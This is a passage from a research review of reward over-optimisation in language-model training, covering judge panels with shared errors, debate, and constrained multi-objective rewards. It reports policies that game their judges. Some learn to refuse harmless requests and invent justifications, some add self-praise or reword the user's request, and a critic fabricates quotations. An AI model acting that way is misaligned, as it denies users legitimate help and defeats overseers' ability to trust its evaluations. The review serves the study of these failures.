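where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for correct answers, and μ₀ and σ₀ those for wrong ones. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviations differ by 0.25, this happens at about 3,000 draws. If they differ by 0.5, it happens at about 7. Beyond that point, drawing more answers makes a wrong choice more likely.

Such failures seem to be uncommon in best-of-n with existing reward models. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 pairings of model and task, all on one programming benchmark, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer. For one reward model, accuracy peaked at best-of-2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at best-of-32. Three others did worse than random choice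 from the start, and the largest loss was 17 points. These results cover only 32 draws, and a heavy tail could still lower accuracy with more draws.

A check that used known correct answers gave the best warning of these failures. When Gui and colleagues used only the spread of the top scores, their predictions were no better than chance. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) instead uses the shape of the scores on each prompt to decide how cautiously to select, and reports better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. Nobody has compared the two methods directly, but the shape of the scores alone cannot show whether a high score reflects quality or a shared error.

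### Finding an outside check

An outside check can be imperfect, but its errors must be unrelated to the panel's. Even random noise in the check can look like an error the judges share, because when the check rates an answer too low, every judge appears to have rated it too high. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance of the averaged error was 0.625, but measuring against a check with noise of variance 1 gave 1.626. Using two checks with independent errors solves this problem. When they measured the panel's error against each check, the covariance of the two results was 0.623. The same noise can make estimates of a panel's effective number too low when they use one imperfect judge as the standard.

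Exact verifiers, such as answer keys and program tests, work quite differently from language models, so they make good outside checks where they exist. They can still be uninformative. Afrin and Shihab tried a programming benchmark on which no program from their small generator passed the tests, so every answer got the same mark.

A verifier also checks only what someone has specified. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had language models translate the criteria of clinical trials into Dafny, a programming language that can prove that code meets a specification. When the same model translated the same text twice, the two versions agreed only 59.3 per cent of the time. Some programs passed the check by calling the specification they were supposed to implement independently.

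People can notice problems that no answer key covers, but their grades are expensive. New grades from similar people under similar conditions would probably also miss the errors that reward models learned from the original labels, such as a preference for longer summaries. Human graders are a better check if they have more time than the original labellers, or a reference answer or expertise that those labellers lacked.

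A second language model is cheap and can judge almost any task, but coming from a different company is weak evidence that its errors are independent of the first model's. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had disclosed no direct link between the models.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared judges on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The errors of a frontier model and a smaller open model had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open models to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83.

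The open models were right only about 66 per cent of the time, which makes them poor replacements for a frontier judge. They may still be useful for finding shared errors, because a noisy check becomes informative over many answers if its noise is independent, but will miss any errors it shares with the panel, however many answers are checked. The mixed panel was slightly more accurate than the six frontier models on RewardBench (91.5 against 90.0 per cent), though less accurate than the three-model panel (93.3).

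Frontier models may share fewer errors on longer tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 16.1 per cent on average on research tasks and 20.6 per cent on programming tasks. These figures are hard to compare with correlations, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how often each judge is wrong. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all errors made by either judge, two independent judges that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time would overlap by about 5 per cent. At an error rate of 30 per cent each, they would overlap by about 18 per cent.

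The choice of check matters most on open-ended prompts, which have no answer key. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Mistral, as possible outside checks. On mathematics problems, the two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42, and among problems with at least one correct candidate, the models ranked a correct answer first 73 and 66 per cent of the time. On open-ended prompts, the correlation was −0.21, so at least one model must have been a poor guide to quality, but it was impossible to tell which from the scores.

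## Outputs trained to please one judge that also mislead others

A varied panel protects against an exploit only if answers that fool one judge don't fool too many of the others. Kohli's nine judges shared many errors on fixed sentence pairs, but a policy in training writes answers that no fixed test set contains. Those answers may exploit a quirk of the judge used in training, or they may mislead language models more generally.

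### A gold judge that the policy fooled

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Yale, adapted the gold-model experiment to language-model judges. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, reasoned in writing before scoring each answer from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models, on about 164,000 of these scores.

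The researchers trained some of the smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to give a mark without reasoning first. They trained others, with up to 8 billion parameters, to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its marks, and then trained them further with reinforcement learning. They then used GRPO to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, using one small judge at a time. The gold judge marked the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

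On fixed answers, the two kinds of judge agreed with the gold judge about equally well. Liu and colleagues measured this agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and here has a maximum of 100. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge 85.9.

Reasoning and non-reasoning judges led to opposite results in training. With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the top score from the judge used to train them, while their scores from the gold judge peaked and then collapsed. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and neither did adding a KL penalty at any of the four weights tried with the largest judge.

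With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both marks rose. The gold judge's marks improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, so training looked successful from the curves alone.

The researchers inspected about 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. They found that it had learned to consistently refuse harmless requests, invent a justification and add text that presented the refusal as correct. The gold judge's instructions already told it to mark down answers written to manipulate the score, and more specific warnings did not help.

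A rising gold score is good evidence of improvement only as long as the policy has not learned to fool the gold judge too, so the curves could not have shown this failure.

Further runs suggest why the small reasoning judges led the policy to answers that fooled the large gold judge. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the gold judge's marks without its written reasoning, agreement on fixed answers was still 85 to 86, but policies trained with these judges lost gold score in the usual way. Policies trained with a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge that received rubrics written by the gold judge also lost gold score, although that judge's agreement was 89.7. The judges that imitated the gold judge's reasoning in detail probably picked up its weaknesses too, so answers that fooled them also fooled the gold judge.

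### Results with GPT-4.1 as the judge

The Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark uses GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The table gives percentage scores for two 8-billion-parameter Llama policies and two ordinary models. The adjusted scores correct for style, such as length and formatting.

| Model | Creative writing, adjusted | Hard prompts, adjusted | Creative writing, raw | Hard prompts, raw |
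|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with a judge that marks single answers | 89.6 | 39.1 | 85.6 | 34.4 |
| Policy trained with a judge that compares two answers | 90.8 | 86.2 | 99.2 | 97.2 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 89.3 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 36.4 | 8.2 | 31.8 | 8.7 |

The second policy easily beat o3 on both sets of prompts before adjustment and came close to it after. Its answers contained self-praise and text that changed what the user appeared to have asked for. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's and mark down the competing answer for not meeting them.

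The first policy's strategy worked much better on creative writing than on hard prompts, which include programming and mathematics. The policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark, so transfer to GPT-4.1 was not guaranteed.

GPT-4.1 is also less independent than it seems, because it and the gold judge both come from OpenAI, and the small judges were trained to imitate the gold judge. The results therefore show that an exploit can still work when the judge, prompt and scoring method change, but they are a weak test of whether it works on another company's models.

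Whether a panel helps depends on which exploit the policy finds. A panel that gave gpt-oss-120b a veto would have rejected the answers that fooled only the non-reasoning judges, but it would have accepted the answers the policy learned from the reasoning judges. Adding GPT-4.1 would often not have stopped those. Liu and colleagues suggest using several judges or prompts as a remedy but did not test this.

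### Training against three judges at once

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested transfer between model families and then trained a policy against a panel. The policy, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each school mathematics question in the training set and judged them itself without seeing the correct answer. Training then made the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones.

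Zhou made the policy answer with little reasoning, so it solved only about 21 per cent of the problems. After two rounds of training, the policy accepted 94 per cent of its own answers, up from 72 per cent, but its accuracy, measured against a hidden answer key, stayed at about 20 per cent.

Other judges then marked the same answers. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted, in one of three runs.

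| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all three accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

After training, every judge accepted more wrong answers. The Llama judge changed least, so using a judge from a different model family helped somewhat. The figure for all three judges together varied between runs and averaged 65 per cent after training.

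Zhou argues that the panel failed because all its members respond to the same thing, how plausible an answer looks. But shared errors explain only a small part of the failure. All three judges accepted 581 of the wrong answers, and judges with the same acceptance rates but independent errors would all have accepted about 497. The panel did badly mainly because each member on its own accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The common signal probably matters more in training, which raised the acceptance rates of judges that the policy was never trained to please.

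Zhou then rewarded the policy only for answers that all three judges accepted. Over three runs, the share of wrong answers that passed this test rose from 41 to 73 per cent, while true accuracy did not change. The panel was 36 percentage points more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one at the start, but only 6 points more likely by the end. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in this training, accepted 85 per cent of the wrong answers, up from 56.

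That is higher than the 77 per cent in the table, where the policy had trained against one judge. It suggests that a policy trained to satisfy several judges learns errors that are more convincing in general. But Zhou measured it on 128 questions instead of 1,319, and the held-out judge belongs to the same family as the policy and one panel member. Zhou did not test whether the answers also misled people. All the judges were fairly small, and a panel whose members rejected most wrong answers from the start would have given the policy fewer judging mistakes to exploit.

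Changing the judge's procedure helped far more than adding judges. When Zhou told Qwen3-4B to recompute the solution before judging, it still accepted 72 per cent of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own final answer before comparing answers, it accepted 1.2 per cent, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. Zhou also trained a policy with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only exact matches. Across three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

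Having a judge commit to its own solution before it reads a response needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can compare exactly. In a programming test, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters overrated its chosen programs slightly more when it had to commit first. It is unclear what a judge should commit to before it reads a poem or a piece of advice.

### Which flaws a policy finds

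Some flaws are found in some judges but not others, and a panel can guard against these more effectively. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with the correct result. They tested 14 kinds of worthless answer, including a stray symbol, an opening phrase with no working after it and a bare claim to be right. The table shows how often five judges accepted two of these kinds.

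| Judge | Stray symbol (%) | Opening phrase only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 63 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69 | 86 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 85 | 3 |
| xVerify-0.5B | at most 0.4 | at most 0.4 |

xVerify is a small model built for checking answers, and it accepted none of the 14 kinds on more than 0.4 per cent of problems. The way a panel combines its votes decides how useful such a member is. Suppose R1-Distill-Verifier, Qwen2.5-7B and xVerify vote by majority. The first two accept the stray symbol on 63 and 69 per cent of problems, so they must both accept it on at least 32 per cent, and there they outvote xVerify. If every judge had a veto, the symbol would almost never pass.

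A flaw matters in training only if the policy sometimes produces the answer that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first from its exposure,

N × p × a,

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of the policy's answers that follow the pattern, and a is the rate at which the judge accepts it. In one run, N was 256. The policy claimed special authority for its answer 2.13 per cent of the time, and the judge accepted this on 61 per cent of problems, which gives an exposure of about 3.3 rewarded answers per step. It gave an empty explanation of why it was right only 0.59 per cent of the time. Although the judge accepted 90 per cent of those, the exposure was only about 1.4. The policy exploited the claim of authority first.

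Lyu and colleagues' main experiment had 36 runs. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, easy or hard problems, and three random seeds. Nine more used three held-out judges on hard problems, and three were controls. The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced the 14 patterns on its own only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers planted them in its fine-tuning data at different rates.

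The policy exploited at least one flaw in 12 of the 36 runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate than the model it was built from (97.9 against 93.3 per cent), yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one.

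Different judges tended to be vulnerable to the same kinds of error. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, every successful exploit belonged to one of four of the 14 kinds. But the design partly explains this overlap, because the runs with different judges started from the same three policies and so from the same tendencies. The overlap was also incomplete, since the policy never exploited xVerify.

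All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. Under GRPO, a worthless answer that passes on a hard problem may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, and it then counts about 2.6 times as much as it would on an easy problem. A policy is therefore most likely to learn exploits on the problems it mostly fails.

Blocking a known flaw did little to delay exploitation. In each of four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a fixed rule to reject one pattern, and the policy exploited another. In the two runs that blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited first, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later.

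Lyu and colleagues planted these known patterns in one small policy and used a single judge in each run. The same calculation could use a panel's acceptance rate instead, but they did not try this. The calculation would also miss any pattern the developer had not thought to test, including the more elaborate deceptions in the Meta and Yale experiment.

### One exploited run out of sixteen

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a policy that found an exploit nobody had planted. Su used GRPO to train four models, each with a different combination of rewards. One used only mathematics, another used only question answering, and the other two mixed both with a reward for declining to answer unanswerable questions. For question answering, GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one.

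Only one of the 16 runs went wrong. It used the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, with only the question-answering reward. After about 400 steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct on a separate set of questions rose from about 5 to about 95 per cent. In a later check on 150 questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3 per cent of the answers correct, but only 6.7 per cent of them contained the right answer. Su does not explain the difference between the two scores.

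The policy had learned to use headings, bullet points and sections of supposed context. To test whether the format was responsible, Su had GPT-4o reformat the untrained model's answers without changing their content. The share marked correct rose from 5.3 to 17.3 per cent. When Su had GPT-4o mark the exploiting policy's answers five times, it accepted between 32 and 34 per cent each time, so a vote among repeated calls would not have caught the problem.

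Qwen3-4B did not exploit GPT-4o in the runs with mixed rewards, but this is weak evidence that mixing protected the judge. The three larger models did not exploit GPT-4o even with question answering alone, and each combination was run only once, so chance could explain the result. When Zhou trained a Gemma policy five times with the same settings, it learned to fool its judge in three of the runs.

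Su then gave the judge a much shorter prompt and made its output less random. The behaviour did not return in many later runs, but it had appeared only once in 16 runs before the change, so this is weak evidence that the new judge is safer. If each run had a 1 in 16 chance of showing the behaviour, there would still be about a 27 per cent chance of not seeing it in 20 runs. Su also uses the new judge for evaluation, so an exploit that raised scores gradually could be mistaken for real improvement.

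### A critic instead of more votes

The judges in all these experiments stay fixed while the policy changes, but debate adds an opponent that changes along with the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate on competition mathematics at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a language model's verdicts as the reward.

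A solver writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and a weaker judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. The solver's reward, r, is the share of the judge's eight verdicts that favour the solver, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learns both roles, while the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed. The known correct answers are used only to measure progress.

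Without a critic, the policy learned to fool the judge, even though its reward was also an average of eight verdicts. By 30 per cent through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained commentary written to look like the judge's or the critic's. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell after an early peak.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent, against 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 for a policy trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with a judge alone and training on the correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the later fall is useful because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

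The comparison is not quite even, because debate used a quarter of the learning rate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Some of the delay in reward hacking may therefore come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues also caution that their statistics overstate the certainty of the difference in peak accuracy, because the analysis treats several answers to the same question as independent.

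When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, a single critique protected it less well. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy nearly back to the level of debate with the normal judge, so extra rounds of argument can make up for some of a judge's weakness.

The critic can fool the judge too. In early runs, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words, though such a limit may also keep an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it earned more reward by attacking them. With the weakened judge, it made up quotations and errors. According to Kenton and colleagues, concurrent work by Wells and colleagues found that debate made the solver more accurate while the critic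 increasingly misled the judge.

In a summary also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable as long as the solver improves, because developers keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible for one side. The approach works only if the two sides really compete, and models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge.

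Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a single judge, so we don't know whether a critic protects better than a panel of different models with the same resources. They also used problems with definite answers. A judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one on questions of taste or value.

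## Adding the qualities that one measure leaves out

Panels, outside checks and critics help a judge grade a chosen quality correctly, but they do nothing for a quality that nobody grades. For example, when Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries only for factual consistency, nobody graded how much of the article the summaries conveyed.

### Paying for one task out of two

Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a principal, such as an employer, sets incentives for an agent whose work is only partly visible. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied agents with several tasks, some hard to measure. When the tasks compete for the agent's time, paying for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest.

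Suppose a teacher is content to work eight hours a day for a fixed salary and does not mind how the hours are divided. The teacher will therefore agree if the school asks for four hours of exam practice and four of open discussion. If the school then adds a small bonus for exam results, the teacher earns most by spending all eight hours on exam practice. The school cannot balance this with a bonus for discussion, because it cannot measure what the pupils gain from it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can therefore explain why some employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and their staff respond strongly to incentives.

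Weak optimisation is the closest equivalent in training to a fixed wage. Stopping early or using a strong KL penalty preserves more of the starting model's behaviour, including behaviour that no reward measures.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that even careful designers routinely cannot write a complete reward, for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete. Some contract terms cost too much to enforce, and similarly, there are qualities that engineers cannot yet turn into a working reward. Other terms depend on information that nobody has at the start, so the parties plan to renegotiate.

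### When an incomplete list makes things worse

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when optimising an incomplete list of qualities does more harm than good. In their model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point a robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot maximises a proxy that rises with some attributes but leaves out at least one. The proxy measures the included attributes without error.

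If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute, use the freed resources to raise a measured one and score higher.

That need not leave the person worse off. The main theorem says that utility eventually falls below any level u, however low, under two conditions:

- For every u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a bounded set. Moving far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u.
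- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it, or (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), where U is utility, C is resource use, and sᵢ is the attribute's level. The condition holds if sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, provided that U and C are sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, and that resource costs don't become negligible.

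A small example, which is not from their paper, shows why the minimum matters. Three qualities share 9 units of effort, so a + b + c = 9, and true utility is √a + √b + √c. The last column replaces the square roots with natural logarithms.

| What the proxy measures | a, b, c at the end | Utility with roots | Utility with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3, 3, 3 | 5.20 | 3.30 |
| Two | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | Falls without limit |
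| One | 9, 0, 0 | 3.00 | Falls without limit |

With roots, a neglected quality at worst contributes nothing, but with logarithms the loss grows without limit as the quality approaches zero. For example, if the proxy measures a and b but not c, the logarithmic utility is −1.60 when c has fallen to 0.01 and −6.20 when it has fallen to 0.0001.

As the robot optimises an incomplete proxy, utility can rise and then fall, as in the over-optimisation curves from the gold-model experiments. Suppose the three qualities start at 1, 1 and 7, the proxy again measures only the first two, and utility is the sum of the qualities' square roots. Utility rises from 4.65 to 5.20 as the robot moves effort out of the third quality, c, then drops to 4.24 as c falls to zero, even though the proxy measures the first two accurately throughout. If the qualities start at 0.1, 0.1 and 8.8 instead, utility begins at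 3.60, so the same final state is an improvement. An incomplete proxy can therefore be worth optimising fully if the starting point is bad enough and the omitted quality cannot fall too far.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest with 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the site maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement quality, it ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The simulated site starts with high diversity and well-being, so its utility rises briefly and then falls below the starting level. The same happens with every other pair of measured attributes.

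The argument assumes that qualities compete for something scarce. A mediocre language model may become more accurate and clearer at the same time, in which case rewarding accuracy does not reduce clarity. The theorem describes what happens when optimisation continues until no quality can improve without another getting worse.

### Limiting side effects and changing the measure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and a combination of them, for cases where U has diminishing returns and C has rising costs.

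One remedy is to forbid the robot to change any attribute the proxy omits. Every gain in a suitable proxy is then a true gain. But in the example that starts with a, b and c at 1, 1 and 7, holding c at 7 also prevents any improvement, because a and b already share the remaining 2 units equally. It is also hard to tell a robot to leave alone a long and partly unknown list of things.

The other remedy is for a person to check the state regularly and either change the proxy or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing against the worst possible robot, which could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a measured one before anyone reacts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly. The person can then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity as the proxy and be sure of a gain for a while.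 In the example, this means measuring a and b and stopping when all three qualities reach 3.

Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the proxy measures only two attributes, the most and the least sensitive, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. Starting from a = 1, b = 1 and c = 7, the robot first evens out a and c, giving 4, 1 and 4 and a utility of 5.00. Evening out a and b then gives 2.5, 2.5 and 4, with a utility of 5.16, and further steps bring the utility closer to 5.20.

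Retraining a reward model between rounds, as Wolf and colleagues did, works partly this way if labellers can respond to whatever the latest policy has begun to neglect. But the guarantee holds only if someone notices which quality has become scarce, so a person has to assess all the qualities, even if the reward includes only a few.

### Whether a single number can be enough

A designer who has several measures must decide whether to keep them separate or combine them into one number. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in 2021 that maximising a scalar reward, which is a single number, is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. Their reason, quoted in a reply by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), is that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes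 to risk. Silver and colleagues regard methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases.

Vamplew and colleagues argue that rewards should have a separate component for each objective. They consider a scalar reward too risky for building general AI, even if it could produce intelligent behaviour, because it could lead to unsafe or unethical behaviour. A total can rise while one of its components falls, and someone who sees only the total will not notice. Separate components also let people change the trade-off between objectives later without working out what the old total contained.

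*Reward is not enough* (2022), another critique of the proposal, cites a finding that some desirable tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function, which depends only on the current state and action. One example is telling a robot to walk in any direction as long as it never changes direction. The difficulty comes from the reward's lack of memory, so a single number calculated from the robot's whole route could still express the task.

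The disagreement is easier to judge with a concrete choice. Suppose a policy can give three answers, with these scores out of 10.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 10 |

No weighted sum selects B. B always scores 6, while A scores at least 6.5 if helpfulness has at least half of the weight, and C scores at least 6.5 if safety does. Yet B is a reasonable choice for someone who wants no score below 5. Ranking the answers by the lower of their two scores selects B, because that score is 6 for B and 3 for A and C.

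The lower score is also a single number, so Silver and colleagues are right that a single number can represent the preferred compromise, at least among a fixed set of answers, though a weighted sum may not be able to. Vamplew and colleagues have the stronger argument about design, because choosing and checking the formula for that number requires the separate scores.

### Sums, thresholds, priorities and constraints

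A **weighted sum** trades one quality against another at a fixed rate. It is simple and rewards the policy for every small improvement. But a large enough gain in one quality can make up for any loss in another, so a secondary reward can displace the main task.

A **minimum threshold** removes answers that score too low on one quality, and the rest are ranked by another. Requiring a safety score of at least 5 and then maximising helpfulness selects B. The scores don't need a common scale, but someone has to choose the cut-off, and an answer with a safety score of 4.9 fails while one with 5.0 passes. Thresholds also limit what a policy can gain from fooling the safety judge, because overrating the safety of an answer that already passes brings no more reward.

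**Strict priority** ranks answers by the most important quality and uses the next one only to break ties. With safety first, it selects C. If safety scores are whole numbers and helpfulness runs from 0 to 10, giving safety a weight of 11 and helpfulness a weight of 1 produces the same ranking. With finely graded scores, ties almost never occur, so the second quality has almost no influence, and tiny errors in the safety score determine which of two equally safe answers ranks higher.

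**Constraints** in reinforcement learning usually apply to a policy's average score over many answers. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give a general form that combines constraints with a weighted sum. The policy maximises the average of

w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

minus a KL penalty, while the average of every constrained reward Rⱼ must be at least bⱼ. The standard method turns each constraint into an extra term, λⱼ(Rⱼ − bⱼ), and adds it to the reward. The number λⱼ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that changes during training. It rises while the policy falls short of the minimum and drops, though never below zero, while the policy exceeds it. If the required average is 5, the current average is 3 and the step size is 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.2.

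An average can hide bad answers. In the example, suppose the policy must maximise average helpfulness while keeping average safety at 5 or above, and ignore the KL penalty. The best policy gives answer A five times out of seven and answer C twice. Its average helpfulness is 8 and its average safety is exactly 5, but every A answer has a safety score of 3. The Lagrange multiplier settles at 1, which gives A and C a total of 13 each and B a total of 12. The multiplier is still a weight, so constrained training fails to choose B for the same reason that a fixed weighted sum does.

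Checking each answer separately prevents a very safe answer from making up for an unsafe one. Researchers at Meta did this in 2024 with a design they called a mixture of judges. Several judges, some of them fixed rules and others language models, check each answer for particular violations, and training favours answers that earn a high reward without any violations. But each judge is still a proxy, and the model being trained may learn to produce violations that the judge misses.

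Training with multipliers can also be unstable, because each update to the policy affects the multipliers and vice versa. Li, Ju and Shroff illustrate this with a simple problem in which one player chooses x to maximise xy and another chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each step moves them about 0.5 per cent further away, so they spiral outwards. In more stable problems, the average over all steps approaches the solution while the latest step keeps circling it. This is a problem because developers normally release the last version of a model. Li, Ju and Shroff's method predicts the next change and corrects for it. They prove that the last version then converges to the best policy in an idealised setting and comes close to it with real, parameterised models.

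### Holding each reward at the point where it stops helping

A threshold can also set the point at which a policy stops optimising for a reward. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints this way in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, which they describe as the first study of over-optimisation with a combination of different reward models.

Researchers trained GPT-2, a small and old language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations using two rewards. One, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply. The other measured whether the line had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. The researchers used the average of several other automatic measures of wording and variety in place of human ratings.

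Moskovitz and colleagues first trained policies on each reward alone. Each time, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward kept rising. They call the reward level at that peak the reward's proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the results of all the runs to estimate which pair of reward levels gave the best evaluation score. This pair differed from the two separate proxy points. The rewards were correlated, so raising one also moved the other, and the safe level for one depended on the level of the other.

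Next, they trained policies to stay as close as possible to the original model while holding both rewards at the joint proxy points. Each reward had its own multiplier, which rose when the reward was too low, pushing the policy to increase it, and could become negative when the reward was too high, pushing the policy to reduce it.

Moskovitz and colleagues compared this with ordinary PPO on a fixed weighted sum, choosing the weights from ten trial runs, the same number of runs they had used to find the proxy points. The results, over five random seeds unless stated otherwise, were as follows:

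- Holding both rewards at their proxy points gave the best evaluation score at the end of training. Requiring the rewards only to reach those points did almost as well, though the intent reward kept rising beyond its proxy point.
- Maximising both rewards while forbidding them to exceed their proxy points did worse, which the researchers put down to unstable training.
- When training lasted three times as long as planned, the policy with changing weights was more stable than the one with fixed weights. This test used three seeds.
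- Thresholds 10 per cent too low gave faster progress at first but a lower final score. Thresholds 10 per cent too high led to over-optimisation.
- The joint proxy points worked better than the separate ones.

A variant searched for the thresholds during one longer run, which saved much of the computation. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that they tried only two rewards and that the range of possible thresholds was small, so the search may have started near a good pair.

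The evaluation score measured qualities that neither reward did, and the thresholds marked the point where those qualities began to decline. This protects a quality without adding it to the reward, but only if somebody measures it while setting the thresholds. Every version of the method therefore needs some access to the true objective. If the evaluation leaves out truthfulness, for example, the proxy points will not reflect it.

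### A second test of the stopping points

A reward threshold also can't detect every drop in quality, because good and bad answers can have the same proxy score. A policy can therefore move from good answers to bad ones without changing its average score.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw this problem in a gold-model experiment in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter policy. Constrained PPO kept the proxy reward near its threshold, as intended, but the gold reward kept changing and training was unstable. Most of the other methods they tested, which included a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models, still over-optimised.

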